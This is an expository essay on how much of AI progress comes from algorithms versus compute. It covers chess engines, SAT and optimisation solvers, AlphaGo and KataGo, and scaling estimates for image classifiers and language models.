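Compute and software also interact in chess. At 17.5 million positions per move, halving Stockfish's compute lowered its rating by only 14 points, compared with a rule of thumb of 70. Stockfish's gain per doubling fell below 70 points at around 1 million positions per move, while that of Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, did so only above 4 million. The neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero reached about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only half as much compute to reach that rating. On modern GPUs, neural-network engines can beat classical ones. Measured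 against Stockfish 8, Leela's method therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.5 on the Pentium and more than 1 on a modern machine.

Evidence on how old engines perform with modern computing power is thinner. A contributor to the forum thread *The future of computer chess* says that a 2020 version of Stockfish, which did not yet use a neural network, easily beat Fruit 2.1 from 2005 on the same machine, even though Stockfish had only a thousandth of the time. That would mean a compute-equivalent gain of more than 1,000-fold in 15 years, but the post gives no match score.

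Grace estimated from rating lists that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in computer chess, but called the evidence very noisy. Engines had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. On equivalent hardware, the engine Rybka gained about 200 points between its 2006 version and version 4.1. When a Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a 64-bit operating system, ratings rose by an average of 120 points. The regression that attributes 88% of chess progress to compute may be consistent with Grace's estimate, because compute's share in the regression also includes software improvements that arrived alongside faster machines.

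### Doing the computing before the game

An engine that evaluates millions of positions per move can't spend long on each one, which for years kept large neural networks out of programs like Stockfish. Stockfish 12 solved this in 2020 with NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) traces the design to work by Nasu in 2018. In simplified form, every piece on a particular square contributes a fixed list of numbers, w, to a running total, h. Small further layers turn the total into a score. When a pawn moves from e2 to e4, the program only has to calculate

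h′ = h − w(pawn on e2) + w(pawn on e4)

With 30 pieces on the board, computing the total from scratch means adding 30 lists, while updating it takes two operations. This cuts the work by a factor of about 15 in the layer that holds most of the network's numbers. In the real design, the lists also depend on the king's position, so a king move requires a fuller recalculation.

NNUE runs on ordinary processors during a game, but it was trained on many positions that an engine had already scored by searching. In *The future of computer chess* (2025), a contributor asks whether neural evaluation is a software or a hardware advance, since GPUs made it practical to train networks instead of tuning evaluations by hand. In a match between two versions of Stockfish on one machine, the whole gain would look like a software gain, because the match doesn't measure the compute used in training.

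Google DeepMind went further and removed the search altogether. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion examples. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates from the position alone. To play, the program scores each legal move and picks the best, without considering the opponent's replies.

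The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess. Lichess ratings use a different scale from engine lists, so we can't subtract this from the 3,652 points that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives for Stockfish in April 2026. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can learn to approximate what Stockfish finds by searching. Stockfish still had to search once for each training example, but it did this before the network played any games.

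Playing without search still takes a lot of compute. A network performs about two operations per parameter for each token. If a position and a candidate move take about 80 tokens, scoring 36 moves with 270 million parameters takes about 1.5 trillion operations. A processor core that performed 10 billion operations a second would need two and a half minutes, long enough for Stockfish to search very deeply. The network is practical because a GPU can do this arithmetic in parallel.

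Better training can also replace search during play. *Stop Regressing* (2024) repeated the experiment, changing only the training target. The original method divides the range of winning chances into bins and treats only one bin as correct, while the new one spreads the target over neighbouring bins, so that a near miss counts as nearly right. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the largest network trained this way matched AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player, when AlphaZero searched with 400 simulations. With the original target, the network had beaten AlphaZero only when AlphaZero did not search. The new target greatly reduces the inference compute needed for almost no extra training compute, but only on puzzles.

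### Logic solvers twenty years apart

Chess experimenters mostly imitated old machines by limiting a program's search, but Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran SAT solvers on a real old machine. A SAT (short for satisfiability) solver determines whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For example, "(x or y) and (not x)" is true if x is false and y is true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, among other things.

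Early solvers chose a value, worked out what followed from it and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s, solvers began to learn from each contradiction by working out which choices caused it and adding a condition that rules out that combination in the rest of the search, which can eliminate many other dead ends.

Fichte and colleagues ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. They counted how many it solved:

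| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, solved by at least one | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, solved by at least one | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, compared with 80 for old software on the new machine. The two combinations tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one of the three solvers solved. By that measure, two decades of better methods helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

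From the starting average of 53 problems solved, the new machine adds 27 and the new solvers add 41, but both together add 138, which shows a strong interaction. These counts can't be turned into shares of progress, because they depend on how many of the 200 problems are slightly too hard for each solver.

The averages also hide large differences between programs. Siege, a solver from 2003, solved 37 problems on the old machine and 93 on the new one, while Grasp, from 1996, went only from 73 to 76. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver competition, solved the most problems of any solver on the new machine (195) but the fewest of the new solvers on the old one (77). Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that tuning to modern hardware was one cause. A comparison based on MapleSat19 alone would have made hardware look more important than one based on Glucose, which solved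 106 problems on the old machine.

### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity under constraints that are all sums, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a set of nutritional limits. Integer programming also requires whole-number answers, such as the number of trucks a company should buy. A solver first allows fractions. If the answer is 2.5 trucks, it splits the problem into one case with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3. It drops a case once even the fractional solution is worse than a whole-number solution it has already found. It can add cutting planes, which are constraints that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

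Koch, Berthold, Pedersen and Vanaret (2022) compared solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They estimated that hardware had become about 20 times as fast. Better algorithms made solvers about 9 times faster again for linear programming and 50 times for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, bringing the total speedups to about 180 and 1,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% and 57% of these totals.

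Earlier estimates are much higher. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that commercial integer-programming solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. At that rate, a 50-fold gain takes about six years instead of nearly twenty. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up from solvers between 1991 and 2015 and a 570,000-fold speed-up from hardware between 1993 and 2015. It multiplies them to get a combined speed-up of 450 billion, which is valid only if the new solvers would have had the same advantage on the old machines.

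Part of the difference comes from the period. One release of the solver CPLEX in the 1990s was almost ten times as fast as the version before it, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). Its programmers had added methods from a backlog of published theory, especially on cutting planes. Dating the gain by the release therefore counts much older mathematical ideas as progress made in the 1990s.

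The measured hardware gain also depends on the choice of new machine. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) explains that industrial solvers were designed around CPUs, and that researchers are now developing different methods for GPUs. An old solver would show almost no hardware gain in a crossover experiment that used a GPU as the new machine.

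### Problems that drop out and tests that favour one side

Time limits make these comparisons understate the speed-up. Suppose an old solver needs 100, 800 and 100,000 seconds for three problems, and a new one needs 50, 100 and 200. The speed-ups are 2, 8 and 500, and their geometric mean is 20. With a limit of 900 seconds, the old solver never finishes the third problem. If the experimenter leaves that problem out, the mean falls to 4. If the experimenter records the old time as 900 seconds, the mean is 4.2. Koch and colleagues warned that their own factors considerably underestimate algorithmic progress because current programs solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not finish in any reasonable time.

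Fichte and colleagues had a related difficulty in choosing test problems. Many recent competition problems were too large for the old machine, and a set from the early 1990s was too easy for the new solvers. They chose a collection drawn mainly from competitions around 2009 and 2012. Developers had often tuned their solvers on this collection, which favours the new solvers. However, the collection also leaves out the enormous problems on which the new solvers might have gained most.

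Published running times are a poor substitute for running the old program again. *Integer and Constraint Programming Revisited for Mutually Orthogonal Latin Squares* (2021) compared a modern solver's times with those published in 2002 for a Pentium III, and the old times were shorter on the larger problems. The earlier researchers may have restricted the search in a way they did not document and no longer remembered, but their code was not available to check. Fichte and colleagues also had trouble rerunning old solvers. The source code of siege seems to be lost, and BerkMin would not run on modern systems.

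The choice of examples can matter more than any of this. Grace compared SAT competitions from 2007 to 2011 and found that repeated problems took 19% less time each year. The gain grew with difficulty, from 9% a year for problems that had taken under a second to 24% for those that had taken over 100 seconds. A solver researcher chose another set of results to illustrate progress, and it includes a problem whose running time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. That is a factor of 180,000 in seven years, while a reduction of 19% a year gives a factor of about 4. The earlier period included the switch to solvers that learn from contradictions, and it is unclear what hardware was used, but the selection must explain part of the gap.

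Across six areas, including SAT, games and optimisation, Grace found algorithmic gains 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. Grace warned that people tend to write about algorithms that improve quickly. To avoid this bias, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reviewed 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. They found that about half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the families had improved performance about as much as better hardware had, or more.

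## Go and other learned games: what a victory shows

The search methods that beat the world chess champion never worked well in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, surrounding territory and capturing groups of stones with no free points next to them. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and counting stones doesn't show who is ahead. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, reached professional strength in 2015 by learning to judge positions. Its victories could reflect what its neural networks had learned, the search it ran during each game, or the number of machines used for training or search. DeepMind published enough measurements to partly separate these.

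### How AlphaGo chose a move

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe two kinds of network. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win. DeepMind trained them in three stages, each on 50 GPUs:

1. For three weeks, the policy network learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. The best version predicted 57% of moves correctly.
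2. For one day, a copy of the network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves of the winning side more likely and those of the losing side less likely.
3. For one week, the value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different self-play game.

This adds up to about four GPU-years, excluding the compute used to play the 30 million games. The gain from taking one position per game came from better data. When DeepMind trained the value network on complete human games, the network memorised their results, and its squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. When it was trained on the self-play positions, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

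During a game, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves through repeated simulations:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + u at each step. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability and N is the number of earlier visits.
2. On reaching a position outside the tree, add it and run the policy network on it.
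3. Evaluate the position with the value network and also with a rollout, in which a much faster and cruder policy plays the game to its end. Average the two results.
4. Update Q and N for every move on the path. When time runs out, play the move with the most visits.

Suppose two moves have equal results so far, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The search chooses the first move until it has visited it three times. At that point 0.4/(1 + 3) equals the second move's 0.1, and the search tries the second move. The policy network therefore concentrates the search on the more probable moves without excluding the others.

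The value network was nearly as accurate as averaging many rollouts played by the self-play policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation. This is a large compute-equivalent gain at play time, but it excludes the computation used for training.

### Strength by hardware and by component

Silver, Huang and colleagues ran the same program on different machines, with two seconds per move:

| Processors | GPUs | Elo |
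|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The second GPU added 557 rating points, but going from 8 GPUs to 280 added only 278, or about 54 per doubling. Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908, so AlphaGo on a single machine was about his equal. The version that beat him 5–0 in October 2015 used 176 GPUs. He also won two of five informal games against it, played at a faster pace.

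Even with one GPU, AlphaGo was about 250 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the tournament, which ran on 32 processors and could not use GPUs. Removing the networks one at a time gives a cleaner comparison, because the machine (48 processors and 8 GPUs) stays the same. All four of these versions search and use rollouts:

| | No value network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
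| No policy network | 1,457 | 2,077 |
| Policy network | 2,416 | 2,890 |

Averaged over the two orders in which the networks can be added, the policy network adds 886 points and the value network 547. The versions without a policy network used a simpler move predictor based on small patterns, so 886 is the gain over that predictor. Without search, the policy network alone was rated 1,517, which is 1,373 points below the full program.

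Better judgement can also weaken a program by taking time from the search. DeepMind tried a larger policy network that averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. It won 69% of its games against the match version's network when choosing moves without search, but 5% when used inside the search, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

### AlphaGo Zero

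A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that outputs both move probabilities p and a value v. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, and the number of visits to each move gives a better set of probabilities, π. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

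l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result z, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network learns to estimate in one step the move probabilities that the search needed 1,600 simulations to produce, and the next round of search starts from these improved estimates. The chess networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations went through one round of a similar process.

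DeepMind compared the versions with five seconds per move:

| Program | Machines in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 89 Elo points below the 2015 program that beat Fan Hui using 176 GPUs. At a gain of 54 points per doubling of GPUs, that program would have needed over 100 billion times as many GPUs to match AlphaGo Zero with search, so more hardware during play was no substitute for the new training.

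Search added more Elo points to the stronger network. It added 1,373 points to the first AlphaGo's policy network, with help from the value network and rollouts, and 2,130 to AlphaGo Zero's network.

Leaving out human knowledge contributed less to AlphaGo Zero's strength than its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee suggests. AlphaGo Master had the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games and used hand-built input features. It was 1,119 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was only 327 points stronger than Master. Much of the gain came from the network's design. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of games and found that a newer type of layer added over 600 points and that merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more.

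The figure of four TPUs covers only the hardware used to play matches, not to train the program. In the first training run, which lasted three days, the program played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is over 12 years of computing for one machine, so about 1,500 machines must have run at once. If each had four TPUs, as in the matches, the run used about 6,000 TPUs. The final version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games.

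### The same strength for a fiftieth of the compute

AlphaZero, the next version, applied the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts its training for Go at about 41 TPU-years, and that of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, at about 74 GPU-years. Wu's own program, KataGo, became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo therefore used about 50 times less training compute than ELF, and none of that gain came from hardware. It also won 246 of 400 games against ELF when both had the same GPU and the same time per move.

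KataGo saved computing power partly by varying how thoroughly it searched. Each self-play game yields only one result for training the value prediction, so that training benefits most from many quick games. The policy prediction needs thorough searches, because a short one rarely improves on the network's first guess. For most of its training, KataGo searched thoroughly (up to 1,000 simulations) on a random quarter of the moves and quickly (up to 200) on the rest, and trained its policy only on the thorough searches. This averages at most 400 simulations per move, a quarter of the number AlphaGo Zero used.

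KataGo also predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. If a player lost because of one misjudged corner, the result alone doesn't identify that corner, but the ownership prediction has a large error there.

Wu removed the components one at a time in training runs of about two days, and measured how much longer KataGo needed to reach the same strength without each:

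| Component removed | Extra training needed |
|---|---|
| Mixing quick and thorough searches | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration, with the wasted simulations removed from the training data | 1.25× |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× |

The factors multiply to 9.1, which on a logarithmic scale is 56% of the 50-fold gain. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because several components were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended. Wu also attributes some of the remaining gain to engineering differences. The first four components could apply to many games and together give 3.6×, while the last two depend on Go and give 2.6×.

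The factor of 50 also depends on the reference method. Against Leela Zero, a project that volunteers ran for years, Wu estimates a factor of about 10. The gain may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that finishing more games helps in Go, where games are long, but that a chess program may learn more from searching extra positions thoroughly.

KataGo's developers kept training it after it had matched ELF with relatively little computing power. By 2022 its networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as it took to overtake ELF. As in film rendering, the gains in efficiency were used to get a better result.

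### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training compute can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, small enough that the networks could be compared with a program that plays perfectly.

Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size. A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore won about two-thirds of the games. Jones notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won. Perhaps more compute in Hex mostly gives a player more attempts at finding a good strategy. Strength rose smoothly, though Jones had wondered whether it would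 jump at some point, as if a network had hit on a key insight. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times the compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, down to a minimum of one simulation. If T is the training compute and S is the compute for all the search in later games, then S is proportional to T^(−1.18) at a fixed strength, since log 15 / log 10 = 1.18. The total T + S is therefore lowest when T is 1.18 times S. The more games a program will play, the longer it should train and the less it should search in each game. Jones explains the favourable rate for search by noting that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

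### How much experience a program needs

Sample efficiency measures how well a program plays after a given amount of experience, such as games or frames of video. Strength and compute don't show how much practice a program needed. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years. Each version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, played the equivalent of up to 200 years. A person playing one game an hour without a break would need 560 years to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero did in its first run.

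Researchers often test sample efficiency on Atari video games. They set the score of random play to 0 and that of a human tester to 1. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, a program that plays each game for only two hours, and compared it with DQN, an earlier program from DeepMind:

| | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 1.90 | 1.16 |
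| DQN | 500 times as much | 2.20 | 0.96 |

A few games with very high scores can raise the mean, and EfficientZero beat the human tester in only 14 of the 26 games. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor, raised the mean to about 2.4 with the same two hours of play. By contrast, some of the strongest Atari programs learned from 100 billion frames, which *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts to 52.7 years of play per game.

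A program can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another. EfficientZero learns a model of each game and searches within it, so it does more arithmetic per frame but needs fewer frames. That is worthwhile for a robot, whose practice is slow and can break things, but not for a game that a computer can simulate with very little computation. KataGo did the opposite, using quick searches to play more games with the same compute. The comparison with people is also uneven, because someone playing an Atari game for the first time already knows what ladders, keys and falling are.

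### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

Under the Elo system, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Wang and colleagues (2022) found an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it does not play Go well in general. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved.

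People can learn the trick. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. More search doesn't remove the weakness, since the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

Later fixes worked only against attacks the program had already faced. Tseng and colleagues tested three fixes in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added examples of the trap to its training. For the other two, the researchers trained KataGo through several rounds of attack and defence, and built a program with a different type of network in case the usual one caused the blind spot. Newly trained attackers beat the three programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with variations of the same trap.

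One flaw doesn't cancel KataGo's superhuman rating, since the program still beats professionals who play normally. Human champions may have exploitable weaknesses too. Nobody has ever played millions of games against a fixed copy of a champion to look for them, and such a search might succeed. But a champion who lost a large group to this attack would probably be suspicious of rings in the next game, while KataGo's network doesn't change between games. Its developers have to retrain it, and even then a new variation of the attack works.

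The flaw suggests that KataGo learned rules of thumb that are reliable in the positions self-play produces, rather than the general principle that any group without free points dies. A beginner can apply that principle to a ring. One of KataGo's hand-built inputs marks groups with three or fewer free points, but for a large ring that warning probably comes too late.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

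*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) uses chess and Go as leading examples of a pattern over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method overtakes the program by using much more compute. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as compute grows. He argues that researchers keep making the mistake of relying on their own knowledge because computers don't become much cheaper during a single research project.

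A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human work had only moved, since people still design the networks, the training procedures and the data. Image-recognition networks, for example, have a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears, and learning this from examples would multiply the computation needed. Brooks wants comparisons to count everything used, including human ingenuity and electricity. The psychologist Gary Marcus had already objected to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) calls such claims overstated and argues that AI needs more built-in structure. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues themselves list what they supplied, including the rules, the grid layout of the board and its symmetries. The tree search was also a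 human design.

Sutton's argument implies that the compute-equivalent gain from built-in knowledge shrinks as compute grows and may eventually fall below 1. AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master fits this, though the two runs may have differed in more than human knowledge. In KataGo, Go-specific inputs and shortcuts still saved about a third of the training compute, and Wu concludes that AlphaZero's success has not made such features obsolete. But those runs lasted only two days. Repeating them at 15,000 GPU-days would be a much better test, and a gain still near 1.55 would support Brooks and Marcus.

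KataGo's 50-fold gain also supports Brooks's point that progress takes human ingenuity. Sutton could accept this, because most of that ingenuity went into better learning and not into Go strategy. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton objects to building in what people have discovered and recommends building in methods of discovery. The remaining disagreement is partly about which side's view a well-designed network supports.

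Brooks also warned that the growing cost of training was unsustainable. Companies have so far kept paying, which supports Sutton's view of what works but also Brooks's concern about who can afford it. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods with more compute keep winning. He asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for this to continue, a question neither Sutton nor Brooks settles. Go is an easy case, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and determine who won.

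Language models are awkward evidence for the bitter lesson because they combine general methods and enormous computing power with human-written text. Sutton now runs a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake."

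### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the pace of AI

AlphaGo Zero also revived a 2008 argument between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, over whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. They called this scenario "foom." Hanson expected AI to advance through many small innovations shared among many firms, while Yudkowsky expected a few improvements in basic design to matter much more.

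Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counts the program as evidence for the second view. One laboratory discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a stronger program with a simpler design. In about two years, Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them. Yudkowsky also mentions the four TPUs and the three days of training, but those three days required thousands of chips, and AlphaGo Master had already made most of the gain while still using human knowledge. Go programs therefore improved so quickly partly because a rich company could add machines quickly.

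Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman performance at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that an AI that could do most jobs in the economy would need a complicated combination of tools, so one new tool is little evidence of how quickly it will arrive. Paul Christiano, who proposed the chess crossover experiment, was also unconvinced. In a discussion that he, Cotra and Yudkowsky transcribed, he says that Yudkowsky overestimates how big a jump AlphaGo was.

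According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system could change Hanson's mind. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo later proposed OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as an example in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. The models used a simple, standard design and a great deal of compute, and beat many specialised programs without being adapted to each task. This supports Yudkowsky's view that general designs are important, and it covers a far wider range of tasks than Go.

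The evidence on whether one project can keep a lead favors Hanson. Facebook and a group of volunteers rebuilt DeepMind's method within about two years, and Wu then improved on it with fewer than 30 GPUs. No AI project has yet outgrown the rest of the economy. It would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky if an innovation gave one laboratory a large advantage across many kinds of work and its competitors could not copy it for years.

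## Image classifiers and language models: estimates from published results

Wu could compare KataGo with ELF directly because the two programs could play each other and had trained on the same type of GPU. Such comparisons are seldom possible for image classifiers and language models, because developers train each new model with newer methods, more data and a larger budget, and don't retrain last year's model at this year's budget. Researchers therefore estimate progress in these fields mostly from each model's published performance, release date and training compute.

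### Matching AlexNet with less compute

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown rebuilt later open-source networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses this rate as its historical example. Hardware that doubled in power every two years, roughly as Moore's law describes, would have become 11 times more powerful over the same seven years.

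The figure of 44 applies to one task and one level of accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also found that a translation network from 2017 matched one from 2014 using 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months.

Erdil and Besiroglu replaced the single threshold with a regression over many image classifiers. They estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Halving every nine months gives a gain of about 650-fold over seven years, compared with 44-fold from the single threshold. Some difference is expected because AlexNet's accuracy had become an easy threshold by 2019, which lowers the single-threshold estimate. But the confidence interval corresponds to a seven-year gain of between 10-fold and 2-million-fold, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

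Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the regression study, attributes roughly 45% of the improvement in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. More than three quarters of the algorithmic gain came from using compute better, and the rest from using data better.

### A scaling law that includes the date

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in 2024. They collected over 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had a known size, amount of training text, publication date and test score. The tests measure how well a model predicts passages from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the average error per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally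 likely tokens.

With effective size and effective data, which grow with the publication date, in place of N and D, the scaling law becomes:

L = A/(N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀)))^β

Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible error E because their data gave a poor estimate of it, and including it hardly changed the result. Multiplying out the exponents separates the effect of scale from the effect of the date:

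L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀)), where a = αα′ and b = ββ′

Each term now shrinks either because a developer increases N or D, or because time passes. The fitted values are α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036, and the halving time follows from them:

1. Effective parameters grow at a rate of a/α = 0.004/0.068, or 0.06 a year.
2. Effective data grow at b/β = 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year.
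3. Effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, 0.96 a year.
4. Doubling effective compute takes ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The compute needed for a given error halves in the same time.

Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamples of their data and got a median of 8.4 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to 3.

Almost all the growth in this calculation comes from the data term, which would suggest that models improved mainly by getting more out of each token, but the evidence for that split is very weak. Neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero, and resamples that raise one tend to lower the other, so only their combined effect is reasonably stable.

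Ho and colleagues also tried fixed performance thresholds on the same models. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another 2019 model, halved every 14.9 months. The choice of threshold changed the rate by a factor of 2.5.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates the contribution of a single invention by adding a term for the transformer, the 2017 network design that most language models now use. The estimated compute-equivalent gain is 7.2, or nearly two years of average algorithmic progress, though the interval runs from 3.3 to 46.

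### Three versions of the interval

The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, which Epoch AI's summary of the study rounds to 5 to 14. The version Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference gives a much wider 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. In a 2026 opinion piece for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, the study's lead author, lists nearly the same range (1.5× to 64× a year) as a 95% interval and explains that it comes from updated data. The central estimate stayed the same.

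The *International AI Safety Report 2026* probably still uses the preprint's narrower interval. It cites a 2024 study for a gain of two to six times a year, which corresponds to halving times of 14.3 and 4.5 months, so its range is probably not independent support for that interval.

Small differences in the halving time compound into large differences in the total gain. Ho and colleagues extrapolate that better methods brought a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, using the average rate from their ten best regressions. That rate is slightly faster than one halving every 8.4 months, which would give a 7,400-fold gain over the same nine years. The ends of the preprint's interval for the halving time give gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain between two models in their data.

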